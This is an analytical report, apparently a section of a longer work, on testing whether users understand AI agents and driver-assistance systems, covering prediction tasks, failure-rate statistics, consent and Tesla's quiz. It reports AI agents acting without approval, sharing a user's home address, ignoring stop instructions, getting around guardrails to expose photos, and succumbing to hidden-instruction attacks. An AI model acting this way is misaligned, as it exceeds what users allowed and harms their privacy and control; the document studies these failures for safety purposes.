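If people can learn to predict failures, a prediction task can be part of their training as well as a test. The best evidence that they can comes from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 exam questions, taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses, then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. Those without graduate training in computer science improved the most.

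Average accuracy improved, but accuracy fell on some topics. It rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions that the descriptions did not fit. A warning can therefore make people worse at predicting the model, and an average score would not show this. The study was small, and its participants came from the researchers' own circle. Nobody answered the questions twice without being taught in between, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

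Mozannar and colleagues had earlier tried to teach people about the same model. The teaching appeared to fail, because those who received it did not answer more exam questions correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this was the wrong measure. Someone may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question alone. For an access programme, it is more useful to measure whether users can predict failures, since a user who expects the agent to fail can choose not to give it the job.

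Teaching also depends on there being patterns worth learning. Stringham and colleagues judge this by coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within a group of questions, and by error ratio, the number of wrong answers in the group for each right one. They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, covering 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern would still have had no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. Two models on one set of problems don't establish a trend, but developers may find that a system's remaining failures become harder to teach as it improves.

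### Choosing between explanation and prediction

People can explain a system correctly without being able to predict it, and the reverse. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this with algorithms much simpler than a language model. People whose account of an algorithm fully matched its real objective predicted its behaviour correctly 97.5% of the time. But 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of its behaviour correctly even though their account matched the objective poorly or not at all. Such a user may be safe until their wrong theory leads them to a wrong prediction. An examiner would notice the wrong theory from the user's explanation but not from their earlier correct predictions.

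The table compares the methods for an access programme. It assumes that a teach-back session takes 20 minutes.

| | Teach-back | Comprehension audit | Prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 330 examiner hours for 1,000 users | About 45 auditor hours for each audit, on the pilot's estimates | Running and marking the tasks, again for each new model |
| Scale | Hundreds of users | A few organisations | Any number of users |
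| Ease of cheating | Moderate on a call, easy in writing | Difficult | Easy once the outcomes leak |
| What it misses | Whether the user can tell which tasks will fail | Gaps in topics the auditors did not raise | Why the user expects a failure, and how serious it would be |

A developer could cut the cost of teach-back by having a chatbot run the sessions, as Xiao and colleagues did with their consent form, but this would make cheating easier because applicants could paste the questions into another chatbot. A human examiner on a video call can at least notice someone reading from a screen. But people who are nervous or speaking a second language may understand far more than they manage to say. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for this and to summarise what they have heard so that people can correct any mistakes.

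Applicants may gain less from having an AI do a prediction task than from having it take a quiz. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve. Such overconfidence would result in a poor Brier score, but developers shouldn't rely on this weakness lasting. In *rTaste*, GPT-6 Astra and three other models were overconfident about their experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident. An applicant who knew whether a model tended to be overconfident or underconfident could adjust its predictions to compensate.

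Developers cannot score users' predictions about tasks unlike any they have run, because they have no outcome to compare the predictions with. Predictions also work badly for applicants who have never seen the system, since their answers will mostly reflect what they have heard about AI in general. It makes more sense to let applicants try the agent on a dummy inbox, then ask for predictions before connecting their real one.

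Asking users to explain each prediction in a sentence would combine the methods with little extra effort. Stringham and colleagues did this in a trial run with six paid online participants, and some of the explanations were nonsense or showed that the participant had misread the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of the six responses.

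## Failures that nobody has yet seen

Quizzes, teach-back sessions and prediction tasks all compare a user's answers with answers that the developer already has. The developer has no answers for failures that nobody has foreseen, so it cannot mark a user's answers about them. Rewording the questions or raising the pass mark does not solve this problem.

The developer can still ask users about things that will matter in an unforeseen failure, such as what the agent can access and how to cut it off. The table shows what a check can cover for each kind of failure.

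| | Known failure | Unmeasured failure | Unforeseen failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | A test that counted failures | Reports of failures, without a count of the tasks that went well | None, for the failure itself |
| What the developer can ask | What happens, and roughly how often | Whether it has happened, and whether anyone knows how often | What the tests covered, what the agent can reach, and what to do after a surprise |
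| Mistake to look for | The belief that it never happens | A confident figure | The belief that the list of warnings is complete |

A developer that writes a good list of risks may encourage users to believe the list is complete. Someone who has read careful descriptions of nine risks could easily conclude that there are no others.

### What Meta learned from testing Hatch

Employee testing of Meta's agent Hatch shows how a developer's list of failures grows. Meta released Hatch in the US as Muse on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. Besides the changed password and the unapproved email described earlier, Kumari relays reports that Hatch moved an employee's travel points into a hospitality account instead of doing its assigned task, and directed an employee to order from a scam website. Anyone writing a quiz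 before these tests could have asked about unwanted emails, an obvious worry with an agent that can send them, but would have been very unlikely to ask about misplaced travel points.

Meta reportedly responded with what it calls a "hard gate", which in this case restricts the agent rather than the user. The agent has to pause for approval before certain sensitive actions. This can stop a failure whose cause nobody has worked out, but only if it would end in an action that someone at Meta thought to list.

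Meta also delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure. At the launch, its vice-president of AI products said the agent had met the company's minimum requirements, but that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake". Employees were still reporting problems that week. In one case, an agent that was asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party got around its guardrails and exposed someone's iCloud photos.

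Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* draws on more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she said she had never given it access to. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to access notifications on Android phones. Meta called the incidents isolated and said Muse could access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant.

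Testing an AI system on a developer's own staff may reveal less than it seems to about what customers will experience. Meta says employees have different versions of Muse from the public, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Some failures that employees find may never reach customers, and a feature that works well for employees may fail in the public version.

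Nor do surprises happen only with consumer products: OpenAI did not anticipate its agents' breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A user who expected surprises

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. He said he went into it "like a guinea pig", an attitude that many access programmes would welcome. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), within a day Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived outside his house late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

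Meta warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", according to the same Associated Press story as carried by Boston 25 News. Robb would probably have passed a question about that warning, but he wrongly thought Muse would check with him before sharing his pickup address or accepting an offer. He had chosen "always allow" when he first let it use his Marketplace profile, which contained the address.

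The incident surprised Robb, but it was probably not an unforeseen failure in the sense used here. Meta knew from its own tests that the agent sometimes acted without permission, and it had designed the "always allow" setting, so it could have written a question with a right answer: "You have chosen 'always allow' for Marketplace, and a buyer asks where to collect the keyboard. What might the agent do?" Someone with Robb's belief would have got this wrong and learned something useful. A developer's questions should cover the risks it already knows about before it tries to prepare users for unknown ones.

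Robb had some reason to expect Muse to ask first. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and that there is "no learning curve". Giving a stranger a home address seems at least as sensitive as buying something. But Meta also worried that people who have to approve every small action will start approving them by reflex. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

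Meta's explanation was clearer by November. *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that every purchase needs approval, while for other tasks users can choose whether Muse has to ask and how long their permission lasts. A user who is selling something would still have to notice that accepting an offer is not a purchase, and so does not always require approval.

While selling another of Robb's items, Muse also seemingly suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged. Robb could have understood "always allow" and still not known that the agent might ignore a price limit. Approving each deal himself would have protected him from both problems.

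### What a run of clean sessions shows

A developer cannot estimate how often one particular unforeseen failure will happen. It can, however, put a limit on how often the agent fails at all under the conditions of its tests. Suppose that the agent fails in a share p of sessions, and that one session's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean run, the developer solves

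(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests have not ruled out 1 in 1,000.

At a rate of one failure per 1,000 tasks, someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a week would have about a 65% chance of at least one failure within a year. If a million people each gave it one task a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. That volume is plausible, since Muse had more than 10 million downloads in roughly its first ten weeks. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, a developer would need 3 million sessions without a failure.

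A session also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. One Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. If users notice only half of an agent's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean sessions doubles to 1 in 500. Users may notice far fewer than half of unforeseen failures, because nobody is looking for them.

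The number of sessions can also be misleading. If 30 testers run 100 sessions each, but a failure depends on something about their set-up, such as the phone they use, then the developer has tested for that failure on 30 set-ups, not 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. The Signal problem seems to have depended on the phone in this way. UA.News reports that researchers found Muse could read Signal messages on Android, while iPhones blocked such requests. A thousand testers with iPhones could have used Muse for months without discovering the problem.

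### How many of the next failures will be new

Once an agent has started to fail, the developer can use the record of its failures to estimate how much is missing from that record. Here is an invented log of 40 failures.

| Type of failure | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Reported an unfinished task as done | 11 |
| Replied to the wrong person | 9 |
| Sent a message without approval | 7 |
| Misread a date | 4 |
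| Deleted the wrong message | 3 |
| Six other types | 1 each |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. It divides the number of types that have appeared only once by the total number of failures, which here gives 6/40, or 15%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

This works because each report can be taken out of the log and checked against the other 39 for the same type of failure. Of the 40 reports, 34 have a match. Each of the other six would have looked new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. If that rate continues, later reports will probably include more new types.

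If the 40 failures came from 10,000 sessions, the developer should expect about 6 in every 10,000 sessions to produce a failure not on its list. This figure would probably help users more than the 15%, because it doesn't depend on the agent having already failed.

The estimate is rough with so few failures, and it depends on how the developer sorts them. If two of the one-off failures turn out to be the same type, only four one-off failures remain and the estimate falls to 10%. If every type in the log had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be 0%, but that would not prove the list was complete. The calculation also ignores severity, so a new failure counts the same whether it misspells a name or empties a bank account.

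### When the numbers stop applying

Both calculations work only if future sessions resemble the ones in the log. When an early access programme ends, the developer usually lets in different people, who will do different things, often with a newer model.

Suppose that a fifth of sessions after release involve payments, which the testers never tried. The 3,000 clean sessions limit the failure rate on everything else to about 1 in 1,000, but they don't rule out every payment failing, so the upper bound on the failure rate for all sessions together is about 20%. Engineering judgement, rather than anything in the log, is the reason nobody would seriously expect every payment to fail. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* describes how Meta signed agreements with companies including Sainsbury's and easyJet so that the agent could use their apps more easily. Clean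 sessions from American shoppers, however many Meta had, would be little evidence of how the agent would perform on a British supermarket's app.

Even an improvement to the agent makes the old figures out of date. If the developer in the invented example stops the agent from replying to the wrong person, nine of the 40 reports describe a fault that no longer exists. Six of the remaining 31 describe faults reported only once, so the chance that the next failure is new rises from 15% to 19%, although the agent now fails less often. This assumes that the repair caused no new problems, which nobody can check from the old log. Changing the model could make the whole log irrelevant.

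Attackers also change their methods. Once a developer blocks one kind of hidden instruction, attackers have a reason to try another, so past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

### Questions whose right answer is "nobody knows"

A developer can ask users about the limits of what it knows, even though it can't ask about a failure it hasn't thought of. Suppose it gives users of an email agent this summary: "Testers used the agent for 3,000 sessions, all with email in English, and it never permanently lost a message. In a separate test, 4 of 100 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded. A few testers reported that the agent had changed a password without being asked, but nobody counted how often it could have done so."

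| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How often does the agent misread email in Welsh? | Not tested |
| How often does it change a password without being asked? | It has happened, but nobody knows how often |
| How many of the test attacks with hidden instructions succeeded? | 4 of 100 |
| How often might it permanently lose a message, in sessions like those in the test? | Possibly as often as 1 in 1,000 |
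| Does the summary cover everything that could go wrong? | No, only what people have noticed or tested |

"Not tested" means the developer could try the task but has not, while "nobody knows how often" applies to failures that nobody has measured. "I don't know" has to remain a separate option for people who have forgotten the summary.

The developer has to make sure its own answer is correct. In one post Reuters reviewed, an employee who used Muse for fishing forecasts said it had sent him balances for two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the accounts belonged to someone else. Meta said many reported mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made the information up. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

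If Reuters' readers had been asked on the day of the report whose balances these were, the right answer would have been that nobody had publicly established this, though an engineer with access to Meta's records might have known. About a week later, The Paypers reported that most of the problems Reuters described were understood to come from a bug that Meta had since fixed. A question like this therefore needs a date, and someone at the company has to check whether a colleague already knows the answer.

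### Understanding or a learned phrase

Users who learn that a quiz contains "nobody knows" questions may choose that answer whenever they are unsure. They may also have picked up the general idea that AI is unpredictable, and an answer that repeats this idea sounds wise and is hard to mark wrong.

A developer can check whether users can tell unknowns from known facts by asking about both. Suppose a quiz has six questions of each kind, and one user answers "nobody knows" to five of the unknowns and five of the known facts. Another gives that answer to five unknowns but only one known fact, so only the second user can tell the two apart. To score this, the developer can take the percentage of unknowns each user recognised and subtract the percentage of known facts they called unknown. The first user scores 0 percentage points and the second scores 67.

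A question about a task that the summary does not mention is even better. One such question is "If you want the agent to answer a landlord's text message in Spanish, which parts of that task has the developer tested?" In the invented example, the developer has tested neither text messages nor Spanish. The developer can grade the answer against its test records, and the user cannot answer by repeating a phrase from the summary.

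Asking a follow-up question about what users would do differently helps show whether the knowledge has any practical value. One user might decide to read each reply before the agent sends it. Another might call the task "not tested" and change nothing. The developer would have to ask why, because the phrase may mean little to that user, or the user may have thought about the risk and accepted it.

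Some evidence suggests that knowing AI systems are unreliable in general is not enough to make users check their output. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an in-house agent at Meta posted inaccurate technical advice on an internal forum and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data that they had no permission to view. A Meta spokesperson said the employee interacting with the system had been fully aware that it was a bot, and pointed to a disclaimer on the post. The company offered this as evidence of human error, but it is also an example of someone who knew they were dealing with an AI and still did not check what it told them.

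### After a surprise

People can learn how to respond to a surprise without knowing what will cause it. A developer can therefore use an ordinary answer key to test whether users know how to respond to an unforeseen failure, though few other parts of such a failure can be tested this way. The questions below are for users of an agent that runs on the developer's computers.

| Situation | Right answer | Tempting mistake |
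|---|---|---|
| The agent is archiving emails you did not ask it to touch, and has ignored an instruction to stop | Disconnect it from your email account | Close the app, or tell it to stop again |
| You have disconnected it, and it tells you that it had already put the emails back | Look in the mailbox | Believe it |
| You want to reset the agent and start again | Save the record of what it did and report the problem first | Reset it immediately |
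| It has given a stranger your address, and you have revoked its access | Assume that the stranger still has the address | Treat the problem as solved |

Telling an agent to stop does not always work. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, said an OpenClaw agent nearly wiped out her email inbox despite her instructions to stop, according to Futurism. Closing the app may not help either. Meta advertises that Muse keeps working after people close it, so a user who expects it to behave like an ordinary phone app could lose valuable time.

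The order of the steps also matters. Muse keeps a record of its actions, but its reset deletes all of a user's Muse data, so someone who resets it in a panic may destroy the best evidence of what happened. Reporting also helps other users. The employee who posted about the Signal reminder got a likely explanation from a colleague who had had a similar problem.

None of this helps a user who has not noticed the failure. Robb didn't know about the conversation, so he had no chance to disconnect Muse before it shared his address. A developer should also ask users when they plan to look at the agent's record and what they would check. Better still, it can time them disconnecting a dummy account, since finding the right setting during an emergency is harder than naming it in a quiz.

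### Consenting to harm that nobody can describe

A user could answer all of these questions correctly and still have no idea what will go wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether that user can consent to a failure that nobody has yet seen.

US research rules allow people to consent to unforeseeable risks, but give them some protection. Researchers must, when appropriate, promise to share significant new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue. Consent forms also may not make participants give up their legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. By contrast, the terms for Meta's Muse agent hold users responsible for its actions, according to Head Topics' *Meta Muse AI agent faces early safety mishaps*.

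Consent may not cover failures that nobody has foreseen. Onora O'Neill argues in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to everything the action involves. Robb agreed that Muse could always act for him on Marketplace. In practice this let it give out his address, which he had not agreed to. If nobody has foreseen a failure, even a more careful user could not have read a description of it.

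One reply is that people consent to running a risk, not to each harm that may result. A climber attempting a new route can accept dangers that nobody has identified, because she understands what sort of activity it is. This seems right, but it depends on her knowing roughly how bad the outcome could be, and climbers know that they could die. Someone who lets an AI agent sell a keyboard may be prepared for a bad price without realizing that a stranger could come to their home.

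If what matters is how bad a failure could be, a developer should ask users about that directly. The developer could ask, "If everything this agent can reach were deleted or made public, what would you lose?" A user can answer by listing what the agent has access to, without imagining how the loss might happen. They can then accept the risk of unforeseen failures up to that loss, or reduce the agent's access until the possible loss is acceptable. This works only if the developer has described the access correctly. The Meta employee who received the Signal reminder, for example, would have left her Signal messages off the list.

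Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich question whether valid consent needs so much understanding. In *Informed Consent* (2021), they argue that researchers may have a duty to disclose more than participants must understand. On the usual view, cancer patients who did not realise that their treatment was unproven had not validly consented, but Millum and Bromwich's view implies that some may have, if the researchers were open with them and the patients understood what they were agreeing to. The same might be true of a user who skims a statement about untested tasks. But valid consent would not make that user any better prepared when the agent starts deleting things, so a developer would still have reason to check what they understood.

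Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, relies much less on individual consent. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he considers technologies with so little operating experience that people cannot readily assess their risks and benefits. He regards introducing one as an experiment on society and proposes 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. One is that the people involved are informed. Most of the others concern the experimenters' conduct, including whether they contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the results and stay willing to stop. People should be able to withdraw, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

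Meta's release of Muse meets some of these conditions at least partly. The company started in one country, lets people disconnect the agent, and has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the UK's data protection regulator. The release does worse on reversibility. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, and Robb's buyer still knows where Robb lives. Van de Poel also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment. Two UK regulators talked with Meta before the launch there, but that falls well short of approval.

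These conditions cannot fully replace consent, since a developer could satisfy most of them and still expose someone to a risk they would have refused. But they suggest further questions for a comprehension check, such as how users can withdraw, what happens to their data when they do, and who pays if the agent causes a loss. A user who wrongly believes that the developer will pay has misunderstood the arrangement, even if nobody could have predicted the failure.

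## Whether people who pass use the system more safely

A user can know how to disconnect an agent and still click through every warning. There is little evidence on whether a comprehension check changes how people use AI agents afterwards. There is more evidence from driver assistance, because some carmakers make drivers pass a quiz and then use cameras to check whether they watch the road.

### Tesla's two questions

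Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in April 2026. The first time drivers in the Netherlands try to switch it on, the car shows them a compulsory tutorial and then a quiz. They can use the system only if they pass, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla laat je eerst examen doen voor je FSD mag gebruiken* (2026), so the quiz is a gate. Stumpf, in *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*, gives both questions:

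1. "Select the image where FSD (Supervised) is active."
2. "Are you responsible for safe vehicle operation while FSD (Supervised) is active?"

The first question is worth asking because a driver who wrongly thinks the car is steering could leave the road within seconds. The wording of the second makes the right answer almost obvious. MotorBox describes it as asking drivers to confirm that they know they are responsible, which makes it closer to an acknowledgement than a test.

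The original text of UN Regulation 171 does not require the quiz, although press reports link the two. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires manufacturers to give drivers clear, free information about a driver assistance system, including its capabilities and limitations, how to override it, and what the car does when it goes beyond the conditions the system was built for. It acknowledges that safe use depends on drivers understanding all this, and that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material. MotorBox suggests that the RDW probably asked for the quiz, although the RDW does not mention one in its explanation of the approval.

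Neither question concerns the system's limits. The tutorial covers when drivers can use the system and how it behaves in different conditions, but someone could pass without learning any of that or knowing how to override the system. Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving* mentions cases in which the system drove past school buses with their red lights flashing and struggled at railway crossings. Tesla could not simply use these cases in the Dutch quiz, because the RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. But the RDW and Tesla tested the system in Europe for more than a year and a half, which should have given them plenty of European examples to use in questions.

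Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) in *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). By 21 November, Italy had become the twelfth European country to allow the system (Herger, *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla's FSD*, 2026), and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for an EU-wide vote. It is unclear whether drivers outside the Netherlands take the same quiz.

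Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving" to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany's transport minister called the original name somewhat misleading, according to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*. The new name addresses the same misunderstanding as the second quiz question, and people see it before they buy the car.

It is also unclear whether people who borrow or rent a car have to take the quiz, since press descriptions refer to owners who activate the system for the first time. If the car records only that somebody has passed, a borrower or renter could use the system without having seen either question. Tesla could prevent this by tying the pass to each driver's profile and asking anyone without a profile to take the quiz.

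### Other ways of admitting drivers

In autumn 2021, Tesla used driving scores to decide which American owners could get the beta version of Full Self-Driving. The car scored owners who wanted it out of 100 on habits such as hard braking, sharp turning and following too closely. Tesla admitted drivers with perfect scores first and then lowered the threshold. In late 2022 it dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to any North American owner who had paid for the feature.

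Unlike a quiz, a driving score is evidence of what people do. But Tesla's score measured how carefully people drove by hand, and supervising the car is a different skill. A supervisor may watch the car drive well for an hour and then have a second or two to correct a mistake. Owners also knew about the score, so they could drive gently until they got access.

A driving score is a poor measure of the driver once software does the driving. An Uber driver in San Francisco who uses Tesla's system about 95% of the time said it had raised his score in Uber's app from 70% to 98%, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). The app tracks things like braking and acceleration, which the system now mostly controls.

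Owners of cars made by the Chinese company XPeng have to complete a tutorial and pass a test before the car unlocks its assisted-driving features. XPeng's Brian Gu called this "a 10-minute process" in Auto Express' *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars*. Gu said that customers need to understand the technology to make the right decisions, but also that they "don't know how simple it is". XPeng has a reason to keep the test easy, because it uses the test partly to win over nervous customers.

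### What the cameras can see

Driver monitoring doesn't depend on what people knew on the first day. Under the original text of Regulation 171, when a car is travelling faster than 10 km/h, the system has to respond to a driver who looks away by these deadlines:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Told the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated this more forcefully, with a sound or vibration |
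| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Started bringing the car to a safe stop |

These are the latest times the regulation allows. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds and 500 metres in 18. If the system has to begin a safe stop more than once, the driver must not be able to use it again until the car is restarted.

A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about work. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

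The regulation forbids the system to begin a manoeuvre while it is warning an inattentive driver. In *Article 39*, its case for approval under an EU procedure for new technology, Tesla also asked for an exemption from this rule, and for permission to let drivers take their hands off the wheel provided the car could watch their eyes. The RDW says drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off, so the cameras matter more there than under the standard rules.

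### Whether training changes attention

A few experiments have tested whether teaching drivers about a system improves their understanding or their driving. In 2019, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with assisted driving. Half had first received brief training on the dashboard symbols. The training helped them interpret some of what they saw, but many people in both groups struggled to understand why the steering assistance was inactive.

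In 2020, Gaspar and colleagues at the University of Iowa came closer to measuring behavior. They taught some drivers thoroughly about adaptive cruise control and others much less, then put them in a driving simulator. Drivers who understood the system better tended to respond faster in situations it could not handle. This is encouraging for quizzes that cover such situations. But a simulator session is short, and the participants knew researchers were observing them.

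Drivers' behaviour can change over longer periods. In 2024, IIHS published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system, for about a month. They responded quickly to reminders to pay attention, and fewer reminders escalated over time. But they had learned to satisfy the attention monitor, which is not quite the same as learning to supervise the system. IIHS concluded that they had adapted their behaviour so that they could do other things while Autopilot was on.

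Campaigners and regulators expect supervision to get worse as the systems improve. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that drivers supervise a system less well the more capable it appears, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. UNECE also warns in the regulation that drivers may come to trust a better system to work every time. If they are right, a quiz on the first day tests people when they are probably at their most alert. Six months later, a driver may still know that they are responsible but no longer expect to have to intervene.

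Some people understand their responsibility but cannot meet it. Tesla has promoted its self-driving system to older drivers, including in a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a lawyer who points out that people who rely on the system because of slow reactions or poor sight are badly placed to act as its backup. Even a fit driver may not have time to intervene. US regulators are investigating crashes in which Teslas using the American version ran red lights, partly to find out whether drivers had enough time to respond.

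Figures from Dutch roads can't show whether the quiz helps. After a parliamentary discussion in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". The RDW does not define a relevant incident or specify how much of that distance the cars drove with the system on. There is also no comparison group of Dutch drivers who skipped the quiz, and constant monitoring could explain a safe record just as well.

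Tesla's own data have a similar problem. The company says driver education helps make the system safe, and it reports far fewer collisions with the system on than in Teslas that people drive themselves. But it also describes these comparisons as observational, since drivers choose when to switch the system on. In North America, a driver-monitoring warning came in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers are attentive, but 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and it leaves out any daydreaming that the camera missed. Tesla also reports that drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before more than 90% of lane changes in European tests. Those drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, so they are a poor guide to how owners behave.

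Owners' videos are even less useful. MotorBox reported that more and more clips of the system on Dutch roads were appearing within days of its launch. Videos of a driver asleep or reading would show that some people misuse the system, but not how common misuse is or whether those drivers had understood the tutorial.

### Approving requests by habit

AI agents rarely have a camera pointed at the user. How users respond when an agent asks for permission to act is the closest equivalent to whether drivers watch the road, and people seem to give that permission largely by habit.

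*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study of ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and the tools it uses. Nine of the 16 participants used agents daily. Before the study began, only three of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

These are self-reports from people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. During the study, participants who saw ordinary prompts chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of decisions. They may have been more careful than usual because researchers were recording them, or they may not have had time to get annoyed by the prompts. What users say about their habits may not match what they do, so a developer should check its own logs.

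ConLeash limits the damage from a hasty approval. Suppose an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices. With an ordinary prompt, "Always Allow" would also cover a later search of the user's entire home directory, because both searches use the same tool. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches of the sales folder only. It also accounts for where the results will go, how sensitive the data are, and whether the agent will only read files or also change them. If the agent later tries to exceed what the user approved, ConLeash asks the user again.

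With these narrower options, participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions. ConLeash could then let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without asking, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. The study shows that people will accept narrower permissions if the software offers them, but it does not show that they read the prompts more carefully or refused dangerous requests more often.

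Li and colleagues also replayed 50 sessions from six developers' daily work with an agent. About one in five of the agent's actions (291 of 1,435) went beyond what the user had previously approved. Ordinary "Always Allow" would have caught none of them. The automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, caught six, and ConLeash caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled the actions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, while the automatic mode is designed to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves. Many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. Still, the result suggests that people who fully understand a permission when they grant it can soon lose track of what the agent does with it.

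Participants could also write rules in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone else. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules they wrote. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague to interpret. An access programme could ask every new user to write a few rules like these. Unlike a click, a rule shows what the user thinks could go wrong, and the software can enforce it even if the user stops paying attention.

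### When to ask again

A Jalopnik writer wants Tesla drivers to acknowledge their responsibility every time they turn the system on. Most would probably soon start doing this without thinking, as people do with permission prompts. It is better for developers to repeat a check when users have something new to learn.

The clearest reason to quiz users again is that the right answers have changed. A developer can keep the tests behind its quiz and rerun them on each new model. Suppose the old model followed instructions hidden in emails, while the new one ignores those but follows instructions hidden in calendar invitations. A user who passed last month now has an outdated understanding of the risk. The developer can explain the change and ask one new question about it, which takes a minute. If none of the answers have changed, users don't need to be quizzed again.

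The system should also ask a new question when a user grants a new permission, since someone who understood the risks of letting an agent read email may not have thought about letting it pay bills. The best time to ask is when something real is at stake, as with Windows' requests for folder access, so the question about paying bills should appear when the user connects the bank account.

A user's conduct can be a third reason to check their understanding again. Under Regulation 171, a driver who loses the use of the driver-assistance system for repeated inattention can get it back by restarting the car, and the regulation does not require anyone to find out what went wrong. An access programme could instead ask a user who has approved several obviously harmful actions to explain one of them before continuing. Someone who returns after six months away should probably answer a few questions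 too.

### Widening access gradually

A developer can start users with permissions that can do little harm and add others as each user shows that they can handle them. The stages below are an invented example for an email agent.

| What the agent may do | What the user shows before the next stage |
|---|---|
| Read and summarise email | Notices a planted error in a summary |
| Draft replies for the user to send | Corrects a draft addressed to the wrong person |
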